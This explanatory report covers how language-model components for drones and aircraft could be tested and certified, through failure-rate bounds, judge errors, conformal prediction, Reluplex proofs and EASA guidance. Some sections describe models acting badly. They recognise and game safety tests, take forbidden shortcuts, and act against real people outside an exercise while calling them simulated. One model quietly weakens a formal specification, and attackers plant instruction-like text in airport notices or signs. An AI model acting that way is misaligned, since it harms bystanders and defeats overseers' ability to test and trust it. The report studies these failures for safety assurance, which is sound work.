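Engineers usually keep flight conditions similar to test conditions by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which an AI component is meant to work. For a camera that looks for runways, the ODD might include distances from 300 metres to five kilometres, daylight, and rain below a certain rate. Instruments can measure each of these, so testers can cover the ranges and the aircraft can switch the component off outside those ranges.

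An operator's language has no such scales. The company could limit instructions to English sentences of at most twelve words from a list of a thousand, but that still allows 10^36 sequences, most of them nonsense. The limit would also admit "same as last time but lower", whose meaning depends on an earlier flight, and "go round the hill, not over it", which becomes a different instruction if the speech recogniser drops the word "not". Measuring length or vocabulary can't separate these instructions from the easy ones. A rule such as "clear instructions only" describes the intended domain better, but someone then has to build and certify a program that decides which instructions are clear.

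Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues' programming language for sampling certificates, avoids the problem by building every prompt from a graph and a sentence template. But the tester decides how common each scenario is, and operators may not phrase their prompts the way the templates do.

A company could make it possible to test every instruction by limiting them to standard phrases, which pilots and air traffic controllers already use for most of what they say to each other. If a drone accepted only 20 manoeuvres, 120 altitudes and 360 headings in one fixed word order, there would be 864,000 possible instructions. Testers could run them all, provided the temperature was zero, the arithmetic was repeatable and no history carried over between instructions. They would then need no sampling bound, and the results would apply to any mix of these instructions in flight. But a language model is useful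 mainly for sentences that nobody can list in advance. A few pages of ordinary code could read instructions this regular, and engineers know how to certify such code.

A compromise is to let the operator speak freely, have the model turn the sentence into one of the 864,000 commands, and show that command to the operator for confirmation. The ODD is then exact for the output but still vague for the input. Safety also depends partly on the operator, so the company would have to test how often operators confirm a wrong command.

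### What the judge misses

Even with perfectly representative inputs, a test counts only the failures that its judge recognises. Suppose the judge finds no failures in 100,000 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3e-5. If the judge misses a known share m of real failures, the rate at which it reports failures is only 1 − m times the true rate, so

corrected bound = bound / (1 − m)

If the judge misses 20% of errors, the bound rises from 3e-5 to 3.75e-5, which hardly matters. Testers can estimate the miss rate by planting wrong answers among the outputs. If the judge catches all of 300 planted errors, testers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of errors like those.

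Errors unlike those are more dangerous, because the judge may miss all of them. For example, a judge might compare altitudes but not what they are measured from, and so accept "50 metres above sea level" when the operator meant 50 metres above the ground. Its miss rate for this error is 100%, so the formula divides by zero and the test puts no bound on how often the error occurs. An average miss rate can hide this. If one error in five is of this type and the judge catches all the others, its average miss rate is 20%, which appears harmless, but a later version of the model might make only this type of error.

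A judge that wrongly rejects one good answer in 10,000 would produce 300,000 false alarms in three billion samples. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 5,000 hours, or about three years' work for one person. A manufacturer could pay for that, but keeping the reviewers alert would be harder, since anyone who has dismissed thousands of false alarms in a row may dismiss a real failure too.

If nobody can review every alarm, statistics can correct for the judge's errors on average. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this with a small set of answers marked by people:

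1. People mark the small set, and the judge marks the same answers.
2. The comparison gives the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers that it flags.
3. The testers convert the permitted failure rate α into the rate at which the judge would flag answers if the model were exactly at the limit: α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.
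4. They lower α′ to allow for chance in the samples and for uncertainty about the TPR and FPR. The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share of a large second set.

Feng and colleagues study a case where the failure rate limit is 25%, people mark 100 answers and the judge marks 10,000. Suppose the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. Then α′ is 30%, but the allowance in step 4 lowers the passing mark to about 25%, and a model needs a true failure rate below roughly 19% to have an even chance of passing. If the testers knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true failure rate of 24% would be low enough. The method makes it unlikely that an unsafe model passes, but it also rejects some safe ones. It works better than using the 100 human marks alone only when the judge is accurate enough.

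The correction is useless for very rare failures. With a limit of 1e-9, an FPR of 1e-4 and a TPR of 80%, α′ is only 8e-10 higher than the FPR. To measure the FPR precisely enough to detect that difference, testers would need people to label about 400 trillion good answers. Reviewing the 300,000 alarms one by one would take far less work.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that when people would label the same case differently, some error remains that no amount of training removes. If two examiners disagree in one flight out of a hundred about whether the drone stayed "well clear" of a crane, a claimed failure rate of one in a million has no clear meaning. The company has to replace "well clear" with a distance before the test begins.

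### Failures that come together

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures are spread out or clustered. Suppose a drone's model makes 60 decisions per flight, one decision in a thousand is wrong, and the drone can survive one wrong command but not three in a row. If the errors are independent, three in a row occur in about one flight in 17 million. But a model that misreads its mission briefing keeps the misreading in its context, the text it processes before every decision. If it misreads one briefing in a thousand and then gets every decision on that flight wrong, the error rate per decision is still one in a thousand, but the drone crashes in one flight in a thousand. Testers can distinguish these cases only by running whole flights.

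Copies of a model share the same mistakes, so one oddly worded weather warning can mislead a whole fleet on the same afternoon. Aviation limits on failures are averages per flight hour, so a thousand failures spread over twenty years count the same as a thousand on one day, although emergency services could cope only with the first.

This also makes flight experience less informative. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of two drones on the same day, then n drones provide about as much information about the average failure rate as

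n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With a thousand drones and a correlation of 0.1, a day of flying is worth about ten independent flights. A cautious analyst could count days instead. After 300 days without a failure, the chance of a day with any failure is at most 1%, with 95% confidence, if the days are independent and alike. An operator can also install each new version on a few aircraft first, so that a shared error appears before the whole fleet has it.

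Dependence can arise much earlier, during training. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, examines methods that train models to respect limits on the probability of bad behaviour. Many of these methods replace human verdicts with substitutes, such as a second model trained to score answers. The paper finds that these substitutes can create dependencies that break the assumptions behind a certificate, so a system can appear certified while it still violates its limits. It also derives conditions under which the certificate becomes valid again.

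For example, suppose a drone model makes 1,000 errors per million instructions, and the judge catches 800 of them. The developers train the model until the judge finds no errors, which removes those 800 but leaves the other 200. A new test of 100,000 instructions contains about 20 errors, but the judge reports none. The testers calculate an upper bound of 3e-5 on the failure rate and raise it to 3.75e-5 to account for the 20% miss rate they measured before training. This bound is too low because the judge now misses all the remaining errors. The true failure rate is 2e-4, more than five times higher.

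The remedy is a separate final test, as it is for a company that chooses among several versions. *ProxyGuard* (2026), which covers synthetic stand-ins for real data, requires researchers to register the design of the final audit before they see its data. The audit sample must not have been used to fit the model, set its thresholds or choose the requirements. For a drone, this would mean a fresh set of instructions and a judge that the developers never trained against.

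### Updates, new prompts and new tools

A certificate applies to one set of weights, and two versions with almost the same name can behave very differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reports how often eight models in simulated security exercises attacked outsiders who had nothing to do with the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The rates for three successive OpenAI models rose from 0% to 7% and then 32%. Nobody could have predicted one version's rate from the rate of the version before it.

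An aircraft manufacturer would therefore need its own fixed copy of the weights, which it can't get from a provider that offers the model only over the internet. When it does want to update, it can run the old and new versions on the same instructions and compare their commands. If v is the share of instructions on which the commands differ, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + v

If both versions issue identical commands on a million instructions, v is at most 3e-6 with 95% confidence. The comparison needs no judge, because a program can check whether two commands are the same and engineers can review the ones that differ. It works best at temperature zero, since random sampling would produce differences even between two copies of the same version. Showing that v is at most 1e-9 with the same confidence would take identical commands on about three billion instructions.

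Changing the system prompt can matter as much as changing the weights. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post about a few days' work, describes the effect of adding one line to the system prompt stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. An engineer who had tested the line on Fable 5.1 would have concluded that it made little difference.

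The tested system also includes its tools. If a weather service starts to report wind in metres per second instead of knots, the number 15 means almost twice as much wind as before, even though the model and its prompt are unchanged. The company can fix the format of every tool's output and have ordinary code reject anything else.

### Hostile text in the input

So far, the inputs have come from people who want the aircraft to fly safely. An attacker chooses inputs because they cause failures. Even if only one instruction in a trillion would make the model give a dangerous command, an attacker who finds that instruction can send it every time. If an attacker controls a share a of the inputs and succeeds with probability s, the failure rate becomes

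(1 − a) · p + a · s

If a is one in a million and s is 50%, the second term is 5e-7, even if testing has shown that p is almost zero. Both a and s can rise overnight when someone publishes a working attack.

An attacker without access to the operator's keyboard can still put text that looks like an instruction into the airport notices, messages from other aircraft or signs in camera images that a model reads. Testers can include known attacks in the input distribution, as Chaudhary and colleagues did with jailbreaks, but the resulting bound covers only those kinds of attack. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a neural network alone can be free of serious failures when so many attacks exist, and recommend running it with a monitor. The company can also restrict commands to an authenticated link and keep text from other sources away from the model where possible.

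### Models that recognise a test

Certification also depends on the model behaving in flight as it does in the test. Recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test or a simulation, and some behave differently when they do. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such recognition to nearly the level of American models within months.

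Suppose a model recognises a share r of its test runs as tests and never fails in those. Only the other runs provide evidence about flight, so testers have to divide their upper bound on the failure rate by 1 − r. If the model recognises 90% of the runs, a bound of 3e-5 becomes 3e-4. If it recognises all of them, the test gives no bound. This correction assumes that recognised and unrecognised runs are equally difficult. Testers also have to estimate r from what the model writes, and a model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

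UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines a July 2026 case in which models under test took unauthorised actions against real people outside the exercise. Mythos 5, one of the models, had described its targets as simulated, but the reasons it gave didn't support this. In later experiments, it often took actions that it called harmful when researchers asked about them separately. A pilot's oral exam would therefore be a poor test for such a model, because its answers don't predict what it does in the middle of a long task.

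Newer Anthropic models overstepped far less often in these experiments, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain outside a test. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. For an aircraft, the greater worry is that a model will dismiss a real terrain warning as part of a simulation. A simulator can't reproduce that error, because a model that concludes there that the warning is simulated is correct.

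Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Engineers can't fix the problem with a standard safety margin, because they don't know in advance which way a model's guess about the test's purpose will shift its behaviour.

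This evidence comes from long tasks with tools, many of them in computer security. A model that turns one short instruction into one drone command has much less text to help it recognise a test, so the effect is probably smaller. The company can reduce it further by testing with recordings of real flights, which contain no signs of a simulator. But a recording can't respond to the model's commands, so this works only for single decisions, not for a mission in which each command changes what happens next.

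## Conformal prediction and mathematical proof

A bound on a model's failure rate covers all of its answers together, so an operator can't use it to tell which one is wrong. Conformal prediction gives the operator a warning about individual answers by turning each one into a list of possible actions. A long list is a sign that the model is unsure. Mathematical proof can rule out a certain kind of error for every input in a defined set, but only if someone can define the error exactly.

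### How a planner decides to ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced conformal prediction to planning with language models. Their system, KnowNo, turns each planning step into a multiple-choice question. The model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and a program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo adjusts for them with calibration cases, which are situations where people have already marked the right action:

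1. For each of n calibration cases, KnowNo calculates a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model almost overlooked it.
2. The developers choose a permitted error rate ε. KnowNo sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is q.
3. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set.
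4. If the set holds one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot shows the set to a person, who picks the right action, or stops the robot if the right action isn't there.

Suppose a drone company has 19 calibration cases and permits an error rate of 10%. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, an option needs a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the set. An operator types "land by the hangar", but there is open ground on both sides of it:

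| Option | Probability | In the set at ε = 10% | At 5% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: land north of the hangar | 0.48 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: land south of the hangar | 0.37 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: hover above the hangar | 0.10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| D: return to the launch point | 0.04 | No | No | Yes |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.01 | No | No | Yes |

At 10%, the drone asks, "North or south?" If the operator had typed "come home" and the model had given returning a probability of 0.92, the drone would have flown back without asking. At 5%, k is 19, so the threshold comes from the highest score. If that score is 0.93, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.07, and the operator also has to consider hovering. At 4%, k is 20, but there are only 19 scores, so KnowNo has to keep every option.

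Ren and colleagues treat a mission with several steps as one case and give it the score of its worst step, so the permitted error rate applies to whole missions.

In one experiment, a robot arm used KnowNo to sort toy food according to a person's preferences, about which the model had only partial information. The target was a correct plan in 75% of trials, and KnowNo achieved 76%, compared with 41% for the same model without help. The robot requested help in 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks succeeded, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution.

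The guarantee doesn't require a good model. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for, the plans still met the 85% target, but the robot asked a person for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. A planner that always asked would meet any target. The reliability comes largely from the person, who Ren and colleagues assume always answers correctly. A robot arm can wait for the answer, but a drone with a short battery life may not be able to.

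Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, point out that developers usually apply conformal prediction only after training, so nothing in the training discourages long lists. They add a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = average of ψ · max(0, p_rival − δ)

δ is the threshold for entering the set, p_rival is the highest probability of any wrong action, and ψ is close to 1 if the right action is in the set and close to 0 if it isn't. The penalty therefore applies when the set contains both the right action and a wrong one. If the right action is missing, the ordinary training objective has to bring it into the set first. Because training changes the model's probabilities, the program recalculates δ at regular intervals, and the finished model must be calibrated again before use. In a simulated grid world with written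 instructions, this method reduced requests for help compared with ordinary fine-tuning and an earlier conformal training method. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that navigate by written directions and camera images, which is closer to what a drone does.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, then

P(right action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

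Cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is when they all come independently from the same distribution. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), or slightly more if there are ties. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same result to decide when to alert during test flights, so that the monitor misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous situations. The formula holds for any model and any distribution of scores, provided the cases are exchangeable. This condition fails when operators in service phrase their instructions differently from the people who supplied the calibration cases.

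The guarantee holds only on average across cases. If 5% of a drone's instructions come during emergencies, a planner with a permitted error rate of 5% could leave out the right action in every emergency and still satisfy the guarantee.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to the actions the drone takes without asking. Suppose a planner asks for help in 80 cases out of 100 and acts alone in the other 20. If it misses the right action in five cases, all five could be among those 20, making a quarter of its unassisted actions wrong. These misses are the dangerous ones because the operator never sees a list of options and so cannot notice that the right one is missing.

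As in the example with 19 cases, the size of the calibration set limits how low the error rate can be set. If ε is below 1/(n + 1), k is larger than n and the prediction set contains every option, which makes it useless. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The one it did draw may be easier than usual, which can push the actual error rate above ε. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter version that holds with a stated confidence for the particular calibration set. If the threshold is the highest of n scores, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound for n runs without a failure.

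| Calibration cases | Lowest useful ε, on average | 95% bound for one particular calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 14.6% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 1 million | 1e-6 | 3e-6 |
| 1 billion | 1e-9 | 3e-9 |

Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a billion therefore takes at least a billion calibration cases, or three billion for 95% confidence. People also have to label the right action in each case. Ren and colleagues needed an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples. At that pace, labelling a billion would take one person about 1,900 years of full-time work. Conformal prediction is a sensible way to decide when a planner should ask a question, but it does not reduce the amount of data needed to demonstrate the failure rates that the rules for large aeroplanes require.

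### Proving a property of the ACAS Xu networks

A proof does not depend on how many cases anyone has collected. The best-known proofs about neural networks concern a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally relied on a table of more than two gigabytes that matched sensor measurements to advice, and its developers worried that certified avionics hardware couldn't hold it. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft, and produces five scores, one for each piece of advice: clear of conflict (COC), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

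Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can go wrong at inputs that lie between the tested ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties for every input in a range. One of them, in words, is: "If the other aircraft is directly ahead and coming towards this one, the network does not answer 'clear of conflict'." In symbols:

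1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ y_COC > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

Here ρ is the distance to the other aircraft in feet. The angles θ and ψ, in radians, are the other aircraft's direction and its heading relative to this one. The two speeds are in feet per second, and the y values are the network's scores.

Each network has 300 hidden nodes. A node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If someone knew which nodes were positive, the rest of the network would be a set of linear equations, which the standard simplex method could solve quickly. But 300 nodes allow 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, far too many to try.

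Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in the range for which COC does have the lowest score. It begins with values that break some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x). They ask whether its output can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1:

1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
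2. The two hidden nodes now have to add up to 0.5, so it sets the output of the first node to 0.5.
3. That node's input is still zero, which breaks the ReLU rule, so it raises the input to 0.5.
4. The node's input has to equal x, so it sets x to 0.5. The second node then receives −0.5 and correctly gives zero.

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is the answer. To see how a proof works, suppose some input could make the output reach 1.5. The first node can't exceed 1 because x can't, and the second always gives zero because its input is never positive. The output is therefore at most 1, which contradicts the supposition and proves that no such input exists.

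When repairs to a node keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where the node is active and another where it gives zero. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others. These are some of the results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for COC stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
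| Same situation: COC never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft ahead and approaching: COC doesn't win | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": COC or "weak left" wins | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Time ran out |

The counterexample in the fourth row confirmed an error that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row reflect the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable and that the mistake was in the property.

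The proved properties are also narrower than they sound. Two aircraft in the situation described by the formula would meet in less than a second, so a warning would come too late to help much. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the networks' advice prevents collisions. Their program used rounded arithmetic for speed. They monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this doesn't fully guarantee the results.

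### Why larger networks are so much harder

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding such properties is NP-complete. If a counterexample exists, anyone can check it quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof shows how to disguise a famous puzzle, 3-SAT, as a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. For each clause, a small group of nodes computes

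y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

where each q is 1 if that part of the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results. For a list of 50 clauses, the question "Can the output be 50?" has the same answer as the puzzle. A method that could quickly verify every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and thousands of other problems that computer scientists know to be equally hard.

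This is the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Still, Levy and Perl put the practical limit of exact methods at a few thousand nodes and add that these methods, unlike sampling, need access to the weights. Researchers are still extending the 2017 algorithm. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

Verifiers can handle much larger networks if they use approximate bounds. They calculate a range containing every value each node could take, layer by layer, and the property is proved if every output in the final range satisfies it. Apart from rounding errors, this never proves anything false, but the calculated ranges grow wider than the true ones. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, a simple range calculation for x − x gives −1 to 1, although the answer is always zero. After many layers, the ranges may be too wide to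 prove anything.

In a 2022 competition, tools of this kind proved that very small changes to one particular picture could not change the label given to it by VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they multiply changing values by one another. By 2021, researchers had verified transformers with up to twelve layers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They proved that a slight change to the numbers representing a word could not reverse the classification of one particular sentence. Larger networks may have been verified since, but even a much larger proof of the same kind would cover only one label for one sentence, while a drone planner generates hundreds of tokens in response to sentences nobody has seen before.

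### The missing specification

Faster computers and better algorithms may reduce the problem of size, but they would not help anyone write down the property to prove for a language model, which nobody can do now. ACAS Xu takes five physical quantities as inputs, so engineers can express "directly ahead" as a range of angles, and they can check the answers against the original table.

Suppose an operator tells a drone, "Take a closer look at the chimney, but don't bother the people on the terrace." A proof that the model responds correctly would need one formula that covers every acceptable flight and another that picks out all the other sentences with the same meaning. People use a language model here because they can't write such formulas.

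Engineers can still state some properties that don't depend on meaning. The 120-metre altitude limit is one, but a few lines of ordinary code can enforce it. Engineers could also require the model to give the same command when the operator replaces a word with a synonym. Someone would have to list the synonyms, allowing "thirty" for "30" but not "feet" for "metres". A model that misunderstood every instruction in the same way would still satisfy this property.

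### Checking a plan before flight

The plan that a model writes is much easier to analyse than the model itself. It is a short list of positions, altitudes and times, and engineers can state many of the rules for it in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. G means "always", F means "at some point", and U means "until":

| Rule in words | Formula |
|---|---|
| The drone never flies above 120 metres | G (altitude ≤ 120) |
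| It photographs the roof at some point | F (photo of roof) |
| It stays out of zone B until it has clearance | (not in B) U (clearance) |
| When the battery falls below 30%, it lands within five minutes | G (battery < 30% → F within 5 min (landed)) |

A program can check a plan against these rules step by step, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the plan. If the plan breaks a rule, the program can send that rule back to the language model and ask for another attempt. Unlike repeated statistical tests, repeated attempts don't make a false pass more likely, but they may produce a plan that satisfies the rules only because the rules have a gap. Ramos Silva and Burke built a drone server that runs a simple check of this kind, comparing every uploaded mission with a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross.

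The check is only as reliable as its assumptions about the flight. Suppose a plan takes twelve minutes, the battery starts at 90%, and the drone uses 5% a minute. It lands with 30% left. If a headwind raises consumption to 6% a minute, it lands with 18%. Engineers can assume the worst wind they expect and enlarge every forbidden zone by the distance the drone might drift, but a crane that arrived this morning isn't in the model. Some checks therefore have to continue during the flight.

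Formulas are also easy to get slightly wrong. A rule that the drone must eventually be on the ground would accept a crash. The usual definition of "until" requires the second event to happen eventually, so the third rule would reject a harmless plan that never requests clearance and never goes near zone B.

Engineers can write and review permanent rules once, such as those for altitude and battery, but the rules for a particular mission have to be translated from the operator's plain language into temporal logic. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies conformal prediction to this translation. Proving that a plan satisfies the translated rules doesn't correct a wrong translation. If 5% of the translations are wrong, up to 5% of the plans may be proved correct against rules that the operator never intended. Using the same model for the plan and the rules makes this worse, because if it interprets "go round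 the hill" as "go over the hill" both times, the plan will satisfy the wrong rule.

### Code that a model writes and a checker proves

A language model can also do its work before flight, writing conventional code and a proof that the code is correct. Only the code goes on board. A proof checker, a fairly small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model tries again.

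For example, a model might write a function that limits altitude:

limit(a) = 120 if a > 120, otherwise a

The theorem is that limit(a) ≤ 120 for every number a. If a is above 120, the result is 120. Otherwise, the result is a, which is at most 120. There are no other cases, so the proof is complete.

Real programs need much longer proofs. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about 20 person-years proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models have proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

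Anthropic and Theorem based their specifications on the libraries' existing fuzz tests, so they did not have to invent one for each library. Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of random inputs to make it crash. The project converted these tests into formal statements automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The resulting proof covers every input up to 64 megabytes, rather than only the inputs a test tried. It took about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, some of them security holes.

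EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, and show that each would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code and expects always to be true. The proofs don't cover every way another program might use the libraries.

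The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, so they remain valid even if the compiler has a bug. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gives the same reason for verifying machine code. The project described there proved the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers.

Writing proofs may be the most useful thing a language model can do for aircraft. The software developer can keep the flight code simple enough to certify and use the model to write the long proofs, without having to certify the model. DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, already allows certification credit for such proofs. However, the aircraft loses the ability that made a language model attractive, because the proved code can't interpret a new sentence in flight.

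### What a proof leaves out

Formally verified systems can still have bugs, as Keles points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). The most obvious reason is that the theorem may be too weak. A proof that a navigation library never crashes would hold even if the library always returned the wrong altitude. The altitude limit above has the same weakness. If the language model misreads thirty metres as three hundred, the function returns 120, as the theorem guarantees, and the drone flies four times too high.

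Language models also make specification errors when they write the theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells verification, describes a test in which a model had to formalise the incorrect claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The model restricted x to whole numbers without flagging the change. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the formal statement is true only because its condition is never met, and a checker will accept a proof of it. In another study the paper cites, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning.

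Results for programs look better. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026), Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of problems, and for 81.3% of problems an automatic comparison also found that the specification matched the reference version. Even at the higher figure, about one specification in eighty would be wrong. That is manageable if engineers read every specification, and a one-page specification is much easier to read than 600,000 lines of proof.

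A theorem can also be true of a simplified model of a program but false of the program itself. The proof about the altitude limit assumed ordinary numbers, but computers also have a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as zero divided by zero. The comparison "NaN is above 120" is false, so the function passes NaN on to the autopilot. Tolmach and Klaus report a larger example, in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used database, implements the Raft algorithm. Claude essentially reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Proofs about the machine code avoid this gap between model and program.

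Anthropic's proofs still assume that the chip follows the RISC-V instruction set perfectly and that the operating system behaves as described. At high altitude, cosmic radiation occasionally changes a bit in a computer's memory. One changed bit can turn a commanded altitude of 40 metres into 168 after the software has applied the limit, without invalidating the proof. Engineers need error-correcting memory or a second computer to deal with this.

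Most proofs of correctness also don't cover timing. They show that the program eventually gives the right result, but a flight controller may need it within 20 milliseconds. The delay depends on what is in the processor's fast memory and which other programs are running. Engineers have to calculate the longest possible delay separately and still test the finished software on the flight computer.

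## What regulators ask of machine learning, and where language models stand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not expect proof that a neural network is correct. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft guidance, the agency accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a system that learned from examples. Developers have to limit where they use the system and show that they controlled the data and training that produced it.

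### Who makes the decision

EASA first classifies a system by how much authority it has. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels, numbered 0 to 3. Levels 1 to 3 each have two sublevels. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible use of a language model |
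|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information, with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision | Transcribing radio calls for an archive |
| 1A | Adds to what a person perceives | Highlighting the airport notices that affect a flight |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Comparing airports for a diversion |
| 2A | Carries out actions towards a person's goal, and the person can override it | Entering a route that the pilot dictates |
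| 2B | Shares a goal and the work with a person, who can still override it | Handling a diversion together with the crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a remote person steps in when alerted | Planning and flying a drone inspection |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | The same inspection with no supervisor |

These levels describe how much authority a system has, not how much harm it could cause. A Level 1 adviser that overlooks an ice warning could contribute to a crash, while a Level 3 system that dims the cabin lights would be unlikely to hurt anyone. EASA therefore also assigns each system an assurance level based on the harm it could cause. For aircraft, this is the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A to E.

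Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A approvals before 2035 and the first 3B approvals in 2050. This forecast is second-hand, and EASA's first proposed rules already cover Level 2. But it suggests that companies with a Level 1 adviser face a much shorter wait for approval than those with an autonomous planner.

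### The W-shaped process

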